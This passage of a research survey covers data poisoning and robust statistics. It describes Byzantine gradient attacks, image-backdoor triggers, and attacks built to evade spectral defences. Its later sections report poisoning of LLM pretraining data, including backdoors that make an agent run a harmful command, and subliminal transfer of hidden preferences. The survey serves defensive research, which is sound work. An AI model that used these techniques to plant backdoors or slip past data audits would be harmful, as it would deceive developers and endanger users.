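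The model can also underestimate how hard a problem is, because it counts queries and ignores the time needed to process the answers. *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) mentions a method that uses few queries to estimate the mean of data with bounded moments as accurately as possible, but every known way to run it takes exponential time.

Researchers therefore look for other evidence, most often from low-degree polynomials. They check whether any polynomial in the data, up to some degree, has clearly different averages on data with and without hidden structure. If none does, they usually assume the problem is hard. The low-degree conjecture makes this precise for a broad class of natural problems, as long as the algorithm must tolerate some noise. This condition is needed because some algebraic methods solve problems that the polynomial test predicts are hard, but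 fail when the data change slightly.

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, March 2026) gives a simple problem for which this prediction is wrong. In the dataset without structure, each point is a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random number, so the lengths vary widely. In the other dataset, a small share of the points lie on a single line through the origin, or all lie at the origin. Low-degree polynomials can't tell the datasets apart. But the defender can, by drawing enough points and checking whether two of them lie on the same line through the origin, which almost never happens by chance. The check still works after small changes to every point. Another counterexample, from 2025, hides an error-correcting code in the data.

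This matters for corrupted data because an adversary might crowd points into a tiny region. Averages over the whole dataset could miss such a group, while a search for near-duplicates would find it. The hidden-direction construction instead spreads its points out in every direction except one. Jia and Vijayaraghavan note that researchers still believe such problems are hard. The 2026 result doesn't show otherwise, but I would put less weight on a low-degree lower bound that has no other support.

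### Certifying resilience

A defender might try to avoid hidden directions by checking resilience directly, which means checking that no small group of points can move the mean far. If none can, it doesn't matter where the corrupted points are. This check would also help with clean data that aren't Gaussian but are more resilient than their variance alone guarantees. The best possible error for such data is smaller than √ε, but Hopkins and Li knew of no efficient algorithm that achieves this in general.

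Hopkins and Li give evidence that the check itself is too hard. They start from a problem about networks in which every vertex has the same number of connections. Take a set S containing a small share δ of the vertices, start at a random vertex in S and follow a random connection. The expansion of S is the probability that this step leaves S. The small-set expansion hypothesis says that, for any small η, there is a δ for which the following cases are NP-hard to tell apart:

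- Some set of this size has expansion at most η, so its vertices are connected mostly to one another.
- Every set of this size has expansion at least 1 − η.

Hopkins and Li turn each vertex into a vector, using the eigenvectors of the network's random walk with eigenvalues of at least one half. Apart from one constant coordinate, the vectors have variance 1 in every direction, so the variance test detects no problem in either case. But if a set containing a fraction δ of the vertices is connected mostly to itself, its vectors point in a similar direction and their average lies about 1/√δ from the centre, so deleting them moves the mean by about √δ. If every small set has high expansion, deleting any group of that size moves the mean much less. An efficient test of resilience that could reliably tell these cases apart would therefore solve the network problem.

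They prove a similar result for moments. Under a closely related version of the hypothesis, it is hard to distinguish data whose moments are all as small as a Gaussian's, up to some chosen order, from data with a much larger fourth moment.

These results don't rule out an algorithm that estimates the mean without first checking resilience. Hopkins and Li need a stronger assumption for that, in which the network has only one poorly expanding small set. They introduced this version themselves, so it has had less scrutiny. The results also don't apply to distributions whose moments an efficient algorithm can bound. These include Gaussians and many other common distributions, so the barrier mainly affects a defender who can assume very little about the clean data.

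The small-set expansion hypothesis is still unproved, but the closely related Unique Games Conjecture was proved in 2026. It says that, for a certain kind of constraint, it is NP-hard to tell whether we can satisfy nearly all of the constraints or almost none. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) contains a proof, dated 23 September, that an internal OpenAI model produced. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a version in the proof-checking language Lean covers the full statement.

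That proof doesn't settle whether certifying resilience is hard. Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani explain in *Reductions Between Expansion Problems* (2010) that the small-set expansion hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but the converse is known only for a stronger variant of the conjecture. Disproving the conjecture would also have disproved the hypothesis, so the proof rules out one way of removing the barrier. Two papers from November 2026, *Flows in High Degree Places* and *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction*, still treat small-set expansion as an assumption.

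### A corrupted majority

The filter flags the points farthest from the overall mean, which makes sense only if most points are clean. Suppose 70% of the positive points are corrupted and displaced by 10 units along v. The overall mean is then 7 units from the clean mean and only 3 from the corrupted group. The variance along v is about 21, so the filter finds the right direction, but a threshold of 5 removes about 98% of the clean points and none of the corrupted ones.

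A test of the whole dataset can fail when most of the points are corrupted, because those points can imitate clean data around a different mean. No algorithm can avoid this problem in general, however much computation it uses. This limit doesn't depend on a conjecture about computation.

The defender can still ask for a short list of candidate means that includes a good one, which is called list-decodable estimation. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the list at 2/α candidates, where α is the fraction of the data that is clean, so it has at most six here.

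Choosing from the list takes very little trusted data. If two candidates are 4 units apart, we can project a trusted positive point onto the line through them and pick the nearer candidate. This is right 97.7% of the time, and averaging four trusted points reduces the chance of a mistake to about 1 in 30,000. The list is therefore much more useful if someone can verify a few emails by hand.

Producing the list may take a lot of computation. A dataset with several equally large groups is a mixture of distributions, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that such mixtures can be hard to learn. In their examples, k Gaussian groups in d dimensions barely overlap, but they are separated only along an unknown direction, and along that direction the whole mixture matches many moments of a single Gaussian. About k·log d samples contain enough information to learn the groups, but the computation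 needed by any statistical query algorithm grows at least like d raised to a power proportional to k. The difficulty depends on the groups having an unusual shape, very thin along the hidden direction.

Even when most of the points are bad, they do less harm if they aren't coordinated. In the problem that Jia and Vijayaraghavan studied, the defender can find the points on the line with a simple search even when they make up a tiny share of the data. The remaining points are spread out at random and don't form a competing line, so the defender has only one line to return.

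## What changes in neural networks?

In a neural network, corrupted data can also form a group among the gradients that update the network during training, and among the vectors that the network computes from its inputs. High dimension helps the adversary in the gradients for the same reasons as before. Training often makes a corrupted group easier to find in the computed vectors, although an adversary who expects this can sometimes prevent it.

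### Updates from many machines

To train a large model, a server often divides the work among many machines, called workers. In each round, every worker computes a gradient on its own batch of data, and the server uses the average of these gradients to adjust the model's weights. Each gradient is a point with one coordinate per weight, so the dimension d can be in the millions. Some workers may send wrong values because of a fault or an attack, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that one such worker can move the average anywhere.

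Krum, an early alternative to averaging from 2017, uses only the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours. It can't reject a corrupted gradient that is as close to the honest ones as they are to one another. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) shows that distance-based rules leave the adversary room that grows at least as fast as √d.

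For example, suppose each honest gradient is the true gradient plus noise with variance 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates. Two honest gradients then lie about √20,000 ≈ 141 apart. A corrupted gradient that equals the true one except in a single coordinate, where it is off by 100, lies about √(10,000 + 100²) ≈ 141 from each honest gradient. It therefore can't be identified by distance, even though it is off by 100 standard deviations in that coordinate. With a million weights, the error could be 1,000 standard deviations. Krum was published with a proof that training converges, but El Mhamdi and colleagues showed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that training can converge to a useless model.

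The paper proposes a rule called Bulyan, which applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of gradients. It then averages only the values nearest the median in each coordinate. If fewer than a quarter of the workers are corrupted, this keeps the error in any one coordinate to about the size of that coordinate's ordinary noise.

Errors of that size can still add up over many coordinates, as they did for the coordinate-wise median. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that corrupted workers can do serious damage while staying within the natural variation of every coordinate, if they all deviate in the same way. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 10,000 coordinates has a length of only 50, so a gradient with this shift and no other noise lies closer to the true gradient than any honest one. In the experiments, corrupting 20% of the workers cut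 a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. The adversary didn't need to see the honest workers' data, and the attack also got past Bulyan.

More recent work usually proves a limit on the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest gradients. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) gives an explicit bound on the distance from the true gradient. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it is about

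(V/√N) · (1/√m + 11δ),

where m is the number of workers, δ is the corrupted share of them, N is the number of gradients that each worker averages before sending its update, and V limits the length of the noise in one gradient. The term with 1/√m would be there without any corruption.

The dimension doesn't appear in this formula, but V measures the whole noise vector, which has a length of about √d if each coordinate has variance 1. The bound on the damage therefore depends on the total noise, whereas the filter's error depends only on the largest variance along any one direction. Reducing the noise limits the damage an adversary can do under either kind of bound. Workers can reduce it by averaging more gradients, or by sending a running average of their recent gradients, which is called momentum.

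### A trigger that the network amplifies

The layers of a neural network turn an input into a series of vectors, and the last layer is a linear classifier applied to the final vector. The coordinates of these vectors are the network's learned features. Because training shapes these features, a tiny difference in the input can become a large difference in the features.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to look for backdoors. They worked with CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, and added 250 or 500 images from another class to one label, such as planes labelled as birds. Each added image contained a small trigger (a single altered pixel, an X or an L). The trained network classified about 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, about as many as a network trained on clean data. But when a test image contained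 the trigger, the network usually gave it the label the adversary had chosen.

Changing a single pixel alters an image very little compared with the ordinary variation between images, and a spectral test on the raw pixels failed to find the corrupted group. For the network to fit the wrong labels, however, that pixel must affect its output more than everything that makes the image look like a plane. The corrupted images therefore tend to shift together in feature space, like the group displaced along v in the running example.

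The defence trains a network on all the data, including the corrupted images, and then runs one round of the filter on each label's feature vectors. It removes 1.5 times the assumed number of corrupted images, choosing those farthest out along the top direction, and trains a new network on the rest.

In one test, the corrupted images were cars labelled as cats. They raised the largest singular value, which is proportional to the standard deviation along the top direction, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The feature vectors of the clean and corrupted images overlapped too much in length to separate the two groups, so the shared direction mattered here as well.

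Tran and colleagues prove that the test works if neither the clean nor the corrupted group has variance above σ² in any direction and the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 3%, the means must be about 14 apart for this guarantee to hold, because the lemma doesn't assume Gaussian data. The filter could find a group displaced by only 10 because the clean data were Gaussian, with few points far out along any line.

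In the paper's main comparison, the defence left at most 10 corrupted images in 14 of 16 settings. The worst case left 57 out of 250, which was too few for the new network to learn the backdoor. It gave the adversary's label to 2% of images with the trigger, down from 74%. The defence also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, which made the clean images more varied.

These results assume the defender has a reasonable upper limit on the number of corrupted images. The defender doesn't know which label the adversary chose, so the method removes images from every label and discards clean data. Tran and colleagues tried methods from robust optimisation, including Sever, and found they didn't reliably detect the corrupted images. This may be because the network fits those images well, which leaves their gradients small.

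### When the top direction shows clean variation

Clean features vary much more in some directions than in others, so the direction of largest variance may be unrelated to the trigger. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this was common on CIFAR-10. In one series of tests with a single-pixel trigger, the original defence worked with at least 512 corrupted images but failed with 64 to 256. When it failed, it removed mostly clean images, and the backdoor worked better after the defence than before it.

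SPECTRE rescales the features so that the clean images have about the same variance in every direction, which is the remedy described earlier for unknown natural variance. But the feature vectors have 4,096 coordinates and each label has only about 5,000 images, far too few to estimate the clean covariance robustly. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only a few directions, chosen from those in which the features vary most. They need enough directions to include the one that reveals the trigger, but too many make the covariance estimate unreliable. In one test, 60 directions were too many.

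After rescaling, SPECTRE scores the images with a method from Dong and colleagues that combines many directions and gives more weight to those with high variance. The score is a compromise between a vector's whole length and its length along the top direction alone. With 500 corrupted images and a single trigger, using only the top direction left 118 of them in the data, while the combined score left none. With 250 corrupted images and a two-part trigger, the top direction left 97 and the combined score left 30. In the experiments with the single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely at every number of corrupted images tested.

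Researchers have also applied this filter to federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model on their own data. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* adds a second model, which the server repeatedly retrains from scratch with only the users that a filter accepts. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, the second model doesn't learn the backdoor if the filter is SPECTRE.

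### Separation is not guaranteed

A network can learn a backdoor without separating the corrupted examples from the clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave early evidence of this by testing the original spectral defence on a different kind of attack. The defence was given the corrupted class and could flag 135 images to find 100 corrupted ones among about 800. For most pairs of classes it found none, although flagging 135 at random would have found more than a dozen. The corrupted images were therefore less extreme along the top direction than many clean ones.

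Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, then designed two attacks specifically to avoid separation. They compared these with six standard attacks, using 150 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images with a trigger in most cases:

| Defence | Corrupted images removed, six standard attacks | Corrupted images removed, two new attacks |
|---|---|---|
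| Original spectral defence | 54% to 98% | 10% and 13% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 0% and 7% |

The new attacks still succeeded on 95% and 69% of images with the trigger after SPECTRE had filtered the data. The adversary changed only the data and had no control over training.

When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled images to 1,000, the corrupted group became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. Some difference between the groups remained even at 150 images, but the researchers found it by using the true labels to choose the best separating direction, and a defender doesn't have those labels.

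### Can a trigger be told from a natural pattern?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the problem goes beyond any particular test. Without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, they say, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a pattern that belongs in the data. We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A detector sees only the training set, so it has to give the same answer for identical training sets, however they came about.
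2. A trigger is a pattern that appears in some training images and that the network learns to associate with a label. Many natural patterns also fit this description.
3. An adversary can use a natural pattern as the trigger. In an experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the network more likely to classify it as a cat.
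4. Some natural patterns work as triggers without any attack. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers, which tend to answer "deer".
5. A set of photographs of cats in hats could therefore come from an adversary or from people who like to dress up their cats. A detector that flags the photographs is wrong in one case, and a detector that accepts them is wrong in the other.

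This resembles the earlier argument about two indistinguishable Gaussians. In that case, the defender's error stayed small because the shape of the clean data was known, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

The experiments illustrate steps 3 and 4, and the conclusion follows if an adversary can make the altered images realistic enough. The pasted hats may not have been realistic enough, although Khaddaj and colleagues expect that better editing would solve this. The argument also concerns where a pattern came from, and a defender doesn't always need to know that. Someone who relies on a classifier may want to fix its response to tennis balls even though no adversary caused it.

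Existing defences avoid the problem by making assumptions, and each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Corrupted examples separate from clean ones in the learned features | The adversary designs them to avoid separation |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | A hat works as a trigger too |
| Corrupted examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Correctly labelled images with a trigger may improve it |
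| Common patterns are enough for good accuracy | Many useful patterns appear in only a few examples |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger affects the network more strongly than any other pattern with the same number of examples. To measure strength, let g(k) be the network's average score for the given label on images with the pattern, when the training set contains exactly k other images with it. The strength is

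s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example.

A successful backdoor must have high strength at some k. The network doesn't respond to the trigger when trained without corrupted examples but does when trained with all of them, so g must rise in between. This reasoning doesn't show that the strength is high at the k where the defender measures it, or that the planted trigger is stronger than every natural pattern. If a natural pattern were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

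Under this assumption, the defender can in theory identify the corrupted examples exactly. The proof also requires that the network's output on any image can be accurately predicted by adding up separate contributions from the training examples. If the trigger is stronger than other patterns by a large enough margin, the corrupted examples are the one group of their size that maximises a score computed from those contributions. Finding that group is NP-hard in general, so the researchers use an approximate search. They estimate the contributions by training 100,000 networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10.

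They tested eight attacks that corrupted 1.5% to 10% of the data. Without a defence, networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of images with the trigger. With the defence, they classified 83% to 85% correctly in all eight cases, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An existing defence based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better in six cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary images less, but it reached only 71% in the hardest case. SPECTRE helped little in the six cases where results were available, although it had removed nearly all the corrupted images in the standard attacks that Qi and colleagues tested. How well corrupted images separate from clean ones evidently depends a lot on the attack and the network.

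The strength assumption failed at first in one of the eight cases, where 5% of the images were corrupted. Half of the dataset already contained so many corrupted images that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random subsets of 30% of the data. They could see the problem because they knew which images were corrupted, but a defender would have to choose the subset size without knowing this.

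### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and adjust the spectral defence from 2018. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models that process computer code. The attacks in the paper succeeded every time with as little as 1% of the training data corrupted.

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues compared ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets. They measured how much each attack changed the images, how well the corrupted examples separated from clean ones in the learned features, and how strongly particular parts of the network responded to the trigger. No family of attacks had a small effect on all three. Attacks with nearly invisible triggers often produced examples that separated clearly in the features, while some attacks whose examples separated little required larger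 changes to the images.

The silhouette score measures separation and is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 corrupted, an ordinary patch trigger scored 0.36. One of Qi and colleagues' attacks scored 0.05 and still succeeded on 92% of images with the trigger, but on the other three datasets it succeeded at most 3% of the time. Corrupted examples may fail to separate because the network never learned the backdoor, so a low score means little unless the attack works.

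Most of these measurements require knowing the trigger or which examples are corrupted, and some compare an altered image with its original. A defender who has only the training set can't calculate them, even if the effects are large, so they don't show that a defender could detect every attack.

Inspecting the images by hand isn't a dependable alternative. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators looked for corrupted images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the images whose features an adversary had altered without changing the labels. Defences that compare the data with a supposedly clean reference set are therefore risky too. The performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the reference set was corrupted.

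SAGE instead uses a small set of carefully verified examples, including a few known to be corrupted. It computes features with a network trained on a separate dataset, then classifies each training image by its similarity to the verified examples. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 corrupted images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. It also suppressed four backdoor attacks. The only defence that was clearly better at suppressing them discarded so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

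A few verified corrupted examples show the defender which differences matter, so the defender no longer has to search every direction for an unknown group. But someone has to find those examples first. Han and colleagues suggest that they could come from expert inspection or from investigating an earlier attack, though an investigation may come too late for a defender who wanted to prevent the first attack.

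## Does the problem persist in large language models?

Part of the problem persists in large language models. A few hundred corrupted documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on a dataset can also change a model's preferences even when none of the examples looks suspicious. But these findings come from different experiments. The few hundred documents were easy to recognise as corrupted, while the harmless-looking datasets contained thousands of examples.

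Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on smaller datasets to make it a useful assistant. An adversary might corrupt the data at either stage.

### How many corrupted documents are enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents to the training data, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the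 smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Two more experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many corrupted examples the model had seen. In the other, researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

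Each corrupted pretraining document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and hundreds of random tokens, so a person reading it would notice that something was wrong. The experiment shows how few documents can be enough to create a backdoor, but not whether documents that look normal would work as well. It also tested only simple behaviours, and didn't test whether the backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

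Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour through the whole training process, using a backdoor intended to make an agent run a harmful command. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data corrupted, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing an ordinary-looking trigger, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. The backdoor succeeded more often in larger models, although all the models were trained on the same amount of text.

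However, 0.1% of this dataset was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, ten times the number in the earlier study, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. They ran this test only once, and the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the harder behaviour. Still, 250 documents clearly aren't always enough. The documents in the new study were less conspicuous than random tokens, but each contained the harmful command, so they weren't individually harmless either.

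An adversary also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that only about 0.13% of attempted insertions on web pages would survive collection and filtering. To place 250 documents, an adversary would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages, a range that allows for an even lower survival rate. According to the paper, this is feasible with automation. The number of corrupted documents also matters for defences in which separately trained models vote, since these can tolerate only a limited number.

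### Why more clean text didn't dilute the backdoor

The effect of a backdoor planted by 250 documents need not shrink about twentyfold when there is about twenty times as much clean text, although it would if training were simply averaging. A linear spam filter illustrates a possible reason. Suppose the filter has an extra coordinate that is 1 if an email contains the trigger phrase and 0 otherwise, and no clean email contains the phrase. Each email affects a weight in proportion to the email's value on that coordinate, so clean emails have no direct effect on the trigger's weight. Only the corrupted emails and the regularisation penalty affect it directly, and adding clean emails hardly changes the balance between them.

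Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could compensate for dilution. But that can't fully explain the result, because changing the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

Damage to a model's general performance is another matter, since clean examples do pull against corrupted ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that under certain conditions a small corrupted share ε shifts the weights by approximately

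−ε·H⁻¹g.

Here g is the average corrupted gradient minus the average clean gradient, measured at the best weights for clean data, and H is the curvature of the clean loss at those weights. Estimating a mean is the special case in which the loss is half the squared distance between the estimate and a data point. H is then the identity matrix, and the shift is again ε times the distance between the corrupted and clean means.

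The proof requires smooth losses and an optimum on clean data where the loss curves upwards in every direction. The loss on clean data then generally rises in proportion to the square of the corrupted share, ε, so halving ε cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues developed this theory after pretraining language models on partly corrupted text and measuring their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. The increase in perplexity followed a power of ε, but the exponent wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time, so the ε² formula doesn't describe these models. One possible reason, which the researchers offer only as a hypothesis, is that training stops before all the weights have settled.

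### Data that looks harmless

Fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behavior broadly. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which training on facts about Hitler gave a model a Hitler persona. Each fact may be harmless and fit many people, even if all of them together fit only one. As with the photographs of cats in hats, the facts may not show whether an adversary chose them.

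Other studies of personas use more obvious data. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the training answers display the persona openly, so someone inspecting them one at a time could recognise it. The paper finds a regular relationship between how strongly a persona appears in the fine-tuning domain and how strongly it appears elsewhere.

Some surprising examples come from subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues named in July 2025. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes and extends the original finding. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names owls more often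 than it did before fine-tuning.

The trait can pass through scores instead of text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model with a hidden preference scored a student's answers, and the student learned from the scores. The researchers established transfer in 17 of 48 experiments. They didn't detect it when the judge had the same preference but was built on a different model.

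In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported an attack on fine-tuning data that survived eleven data-level defences, including the spectral defence and SPECTRE. They found that its success depended on the share of the data that was corrupted, not the number of corrupted examples. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later investigations found subtle traces of the hidden preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. The attack is therefore weaker evidence about truly harmless-looking data than the experiments with numbers are.

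### When subliminal learning fails

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that the teacher and student had to share their starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with many pairs of small models. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student had. The table also gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among those students:

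| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

All five results are statistically significant, so transfer doesn't strictly require shared starting weights. But transfer between different models was usually weak. Among the Pythia models (the first four rows), the strongest cases often followed long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general ability.

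How strongly the trait appears also depends on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, and included Qwen's standard opening instructions in every example. Before fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. Afterward, it mentioned them in up to 50% when the same instructions were present, but in about 13% when they were absent. The researchers saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

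They also concluded that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. Feng and colleagues disproved this. When trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student restricted to one direction per matrix named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change freely. But with 500,000 sequences, the unrestricted student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

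Other kinds of regularisation, including penalties on large weight changes, also strengthened the transfer. The researchers suggest that adopting a simple preference is an easy way for the student to fit the teacher's numbers, so methods that favour simple solutions make the student more likely to adopt it. They expect more complex traits to behave differently, but have only preliminary evidence about those. Koh and colleagues had found a similar effect of regularisation in their attacks on a spam filter, although the causes may differ.

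### How far does the geometry apply?

The geometric explanation assumes that points lie at measurable distances from a mean. Documents have positions only after someone chooses a way to turn text into numbers, and different methods give different distances, so there is no agreed mean document. There is also little reason to expect documents to lie in a thin shell around a mean, because they vary in topic, language and length, and these differences affect many coordinates together. An adversary also cannot shift every coordinate of a document by a tenth of a standard deviation, because the result must still consist of words.

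The idea of a shared direction applies more directly inside a model. As it reads text, a language model computes vectors called activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared a teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal:

v = (average activation with the instruction) − (average activation with neutral instructions).

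Adding v to the activations of a model without the instruction made it behave much as if it had the instruction. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a closely matching direction. Undoing the shift along the student's direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it generated the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference.

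They also found that the gradients on such data contain a small but consistent component along the teacher's direction. To see why this can matter, suppose each example contributes 0.1 along some direction, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. No single example stands out, but over 10,000 examples the shared contributions add up to 1,000, while the noise adds up to only about 100.

Repeating the same examples forty times multiplies both numbers by forty and leaves their ratio at 10. Using 500,000 different examples raises the ratio to about 71. This agrees with an experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which forty passes over 10,000 sequences gave the less restricted students a weaker preference than two passes over 25,800. But the agreement is only suggestive, because real gradients change during training. The students' preference also kept rising slowly during the repetitions,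 which the simple model doesn't explain.

Blank and colleagues thought subliminal learning needed an adaptive optimiser, a training method that rescales each weight's updates, because a few very large gradients would otherwise outweigh the shared component. Feng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues later produced the effect without one, using much larger training steps. The evidence for the shared direction is stronger than the evidence for this account of how the student learns it. The shared direction also helps explain why transfer between models is weak, because the same preference can correspond to different directions in different models. In one test, adding OLMo's own trait directions made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same traits.

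The warning about judging examples one at a time also applies to large language models, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about a shell. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies but no connection to one another or to the prompt. In the Pythia models, these draws still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. A slightly unusual frequency is a property of the whole dataset and can't be seen in any single list. In four OLMo models, however, the random draws produced only 5% to 36% of the transfer, and in earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the transfer.

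Mohus, Li and Yang prove a similar point for pairs of features in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025). Suppose two unrelated features each appear in half of a set of images, so that each of the four combinations makes up 25%. An adversary changes some images until 28% have both features, 28% have neither, 22% have only the first and 22% have only the second. Both features still appear in exactly half of the images, but their correlation has risen from 0 to 0.12. A defender who knew the clean data could check every pair, but 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs. The researchers showed that image generators can learn such changed associations, but they didn't test language models.

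The variance test may not work even where the direction carries over, because it detects a minority of points that differ from the rest. In a typical subliminal dataset, the biased teacher wrote every example. If all the examples have the same extra component, the mean shifts but the variance stays the same, so the defender needs something outside the dataset for comparison.

### Checking the whole dataset or the trained model

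One recent defence uses the language model itself for that comparison. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the instruction that best explains a whole dataset. If a teacher followed a hidden instruction s* when it wrote the data, the average prediction loss of the same model under another instruction s is

loss(s) = loss(s*) + (a penalty for the difference between the two sets of predictions).

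The penalty is never negative, so with enough data no instruction can do better than the original. The proof assumes the teacher's answers are unfiltered, and it doesn't show how to find the best instruction among all possible texts. The paper's method, SALVE, first learns a set of vectors that acts as an instruction, then asks the model to put them into words. SALVE builds this description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

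In tests with four animals and 10,000 number sequences for each, 18 of the 20 instructions that SALVE recovered named the correct animal. A similar older method got 17 right, and seven other approaches got none. SALVE sometimes identified the trait even when an ordinary student had failed to acquire it, so a defender could learn about the risk before training. It also worked on examples that researchers had selected from a real dataset to encourage flattery or harmful behaviour, even when they had used a different model to select them.

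These results are promising, but the main test favoured the defender because every sequence came from a biased teacher. If only 1% of the sequences came from one, the correct instruction would improve predictions for that 1% and might worsen them for the rest, so the search would have a much weaker signal. Feng and colleagues add that the same data can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another, so auditors have to consider how developers will use the data.

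Examining the trained model avoids some of these difficulties. Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly and had another language model interrogate them. These audits sometimes revealed the attack, but worked less well when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger. For agents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking commands before they run, for example by requiring a person's approval for risky ones. This check doesn't require finding the trigger or the corrupted documents, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command.

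## What can be guaranteed without finding the corrupted points?

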